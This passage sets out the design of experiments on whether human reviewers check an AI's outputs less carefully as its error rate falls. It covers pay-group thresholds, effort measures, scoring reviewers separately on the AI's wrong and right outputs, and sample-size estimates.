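The $2 group should do much worse when the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 8%, while the $8 group should do better. An experiment with only two accuracy levels could easily miss this, because both groups would improve if the error rate fell from, for example, 20% to 1% or 8% to 4%. The experiment needs at least three levels, with at least one on each side of the threshold. Finding the threshold requires a pilot that measures how long checks take and how many errors they find.

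To answer Collins's objection, the instructions should be identical except for the accuracy figure. The errors should be drawn at random from a single pool, so that the more accurate AI makes fewer errors but not harder ones. Dell'Acqua's two AIs were different algorithms, which probably erred on different applicants. After this simple version, a second experiment could use the natural errors of an old and a new model to test whether a real upgrade has the same effect. Reviewers should also estimate how often the AI errs. A reviewer who is told 8% but believes 2% has a different threshold, and without her estimate the researcher would mistake over-trust for a low value placed on accuracy.

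Experiments should measure effort in more than one way, because time and clicks led to different conclusions about the recruiters. Together, the minutes spent, the number of documents opened and the share of outputs that reviewers accept without opening any documents would show whether people shorten their checks or skip them. Reviewers should see the AI's output before they form their own answer, as they would at work.

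Experiments have to score reviewers' accuracy separately on the outputs the AI got wrong and those it got right. Otherwise, a reviewer who misses more errors but stops overruling right answers can look unchanged. A more accurate AI therefore takes more outputs to test, because its errors are rarer. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points can take about 100 AI errors, which means about 10,000 outputs at an error rate of 1%. Planting more errors would reduce the work, but it would make the stated accuracy false and the errors easier to notice because they would be more common.

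The number of reviewers an experiment needs depends on how abruptly people stop checking the AI's work. If outputs were independent of each other, about 200 per group would be enough to detect a jump in team error from 2% to 8%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, which is more likely if some people stop early and others only check less, would take about 3,800. But outputs reviewed by the same person aren't independent. If a tenth of the variation in errors lies between reviewers and each handles 30 outputs, detecting the smaller rise takes about 500 reviewers per group.
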